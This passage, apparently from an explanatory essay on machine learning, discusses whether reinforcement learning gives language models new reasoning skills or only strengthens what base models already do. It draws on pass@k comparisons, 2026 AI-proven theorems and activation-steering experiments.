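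The task also matters. An agent's search can fail at any of several dependent steps, so extra attempts may help the starting model less than they do on a maths problem. The widening gap that Zhai and colleagues observed is consistent with this, but it needs confirming on more questions. For maths, there is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, and the clearest gains at large $k$ come from changing the objective or adding help from a teacher.

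### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

In 2026, AI systems settled several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These results show what trained systems can do. They also rule out the simplest form of the behavioural claim for this kind of work, because a system can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written.

They don't show which stage of training supplied the skill. Pretraining might have taught the base model every technique a proof uses, and reinforcement learning might have trained it to combine them reliably. Or reinforcement learning might have produced approaches the base model would almost never try. To find out, a developer would have to give the base model a good prompt and the same problems, tools and number of attempts as the trained model. Using a proof checker would remove the problem of lucky answers, since a proof that passes is correct however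 the model came to write it.

The results of such a test could still be open to dispute. Suppose a proof takes 100 correct decisions in a row. A model that makes each one correctly 90% of the time completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time completes it in 37% of attempts. Although the correct decision is already by far the weaker model's most likely choice at every step, only the stronger model has a realistic chance of proving the theorem in an ordinary number of attempts.

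### Is skill a third category?

One view is that skill is just another kind of behaviour, a disposition to write the right steps. If the base model already writes them occasionally, training would only strengthen that disposition. The 29 recovered problems, the effect of "Alright", and the finding that solved examples can nearly replace reinforcement learning on GSM8K all fit this view.

The opposing view is that a skill, like a fact, has specific content. The habit of answering questions is the same for every question, but the right reasoning step depends on the problem. Forcing "Wait" failed for this reason. Making the base model use its own most likely token where the trained model would have chosen a different one also mostly failed for this reason.

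Du and colleagues found evidence inside the network that fits neither view neatly. They identified a small set of activation patterns that the model used for arithmetic. Suppressing them in the trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while suppressing a set linked to formatting made almost no difference. Adding the arithmetic patterns to the model as it was before training recovered only a small part of the gain from training. The earlier model already had these patterns, but they faded during an answer, whereas the trained model kept them active throughout. A fixed addition was not enough to make the earlier model use them steadily.

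Skills also differ from facts in how a model can acquire them. Pass-or-fail rewards are a fairly good way to build skills but a very poor way to teach arbitrary facts. Rewarding a model for a lucky guess at one person's birthday doesn't help it learn anyone else's. But a method that happens to solve one equation will solve many others, so rewards for rare successes can add up to a general ability. Yue and colleagues note that Go programs have surpassed people by learning this way.

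This is a strong reason to treat skill as a third category, alongside knowledge and behaviour, when asking what post-training adds. If reinforcement learning makes a model better at mathematics, that doesn't necessarily mean it taught the model new facts. A base model may also hold the facts without being able to reason with them. Someone who extends the claim to reasoning can still call the difference behavioural, but should then say how many attempts the base model is allowed.
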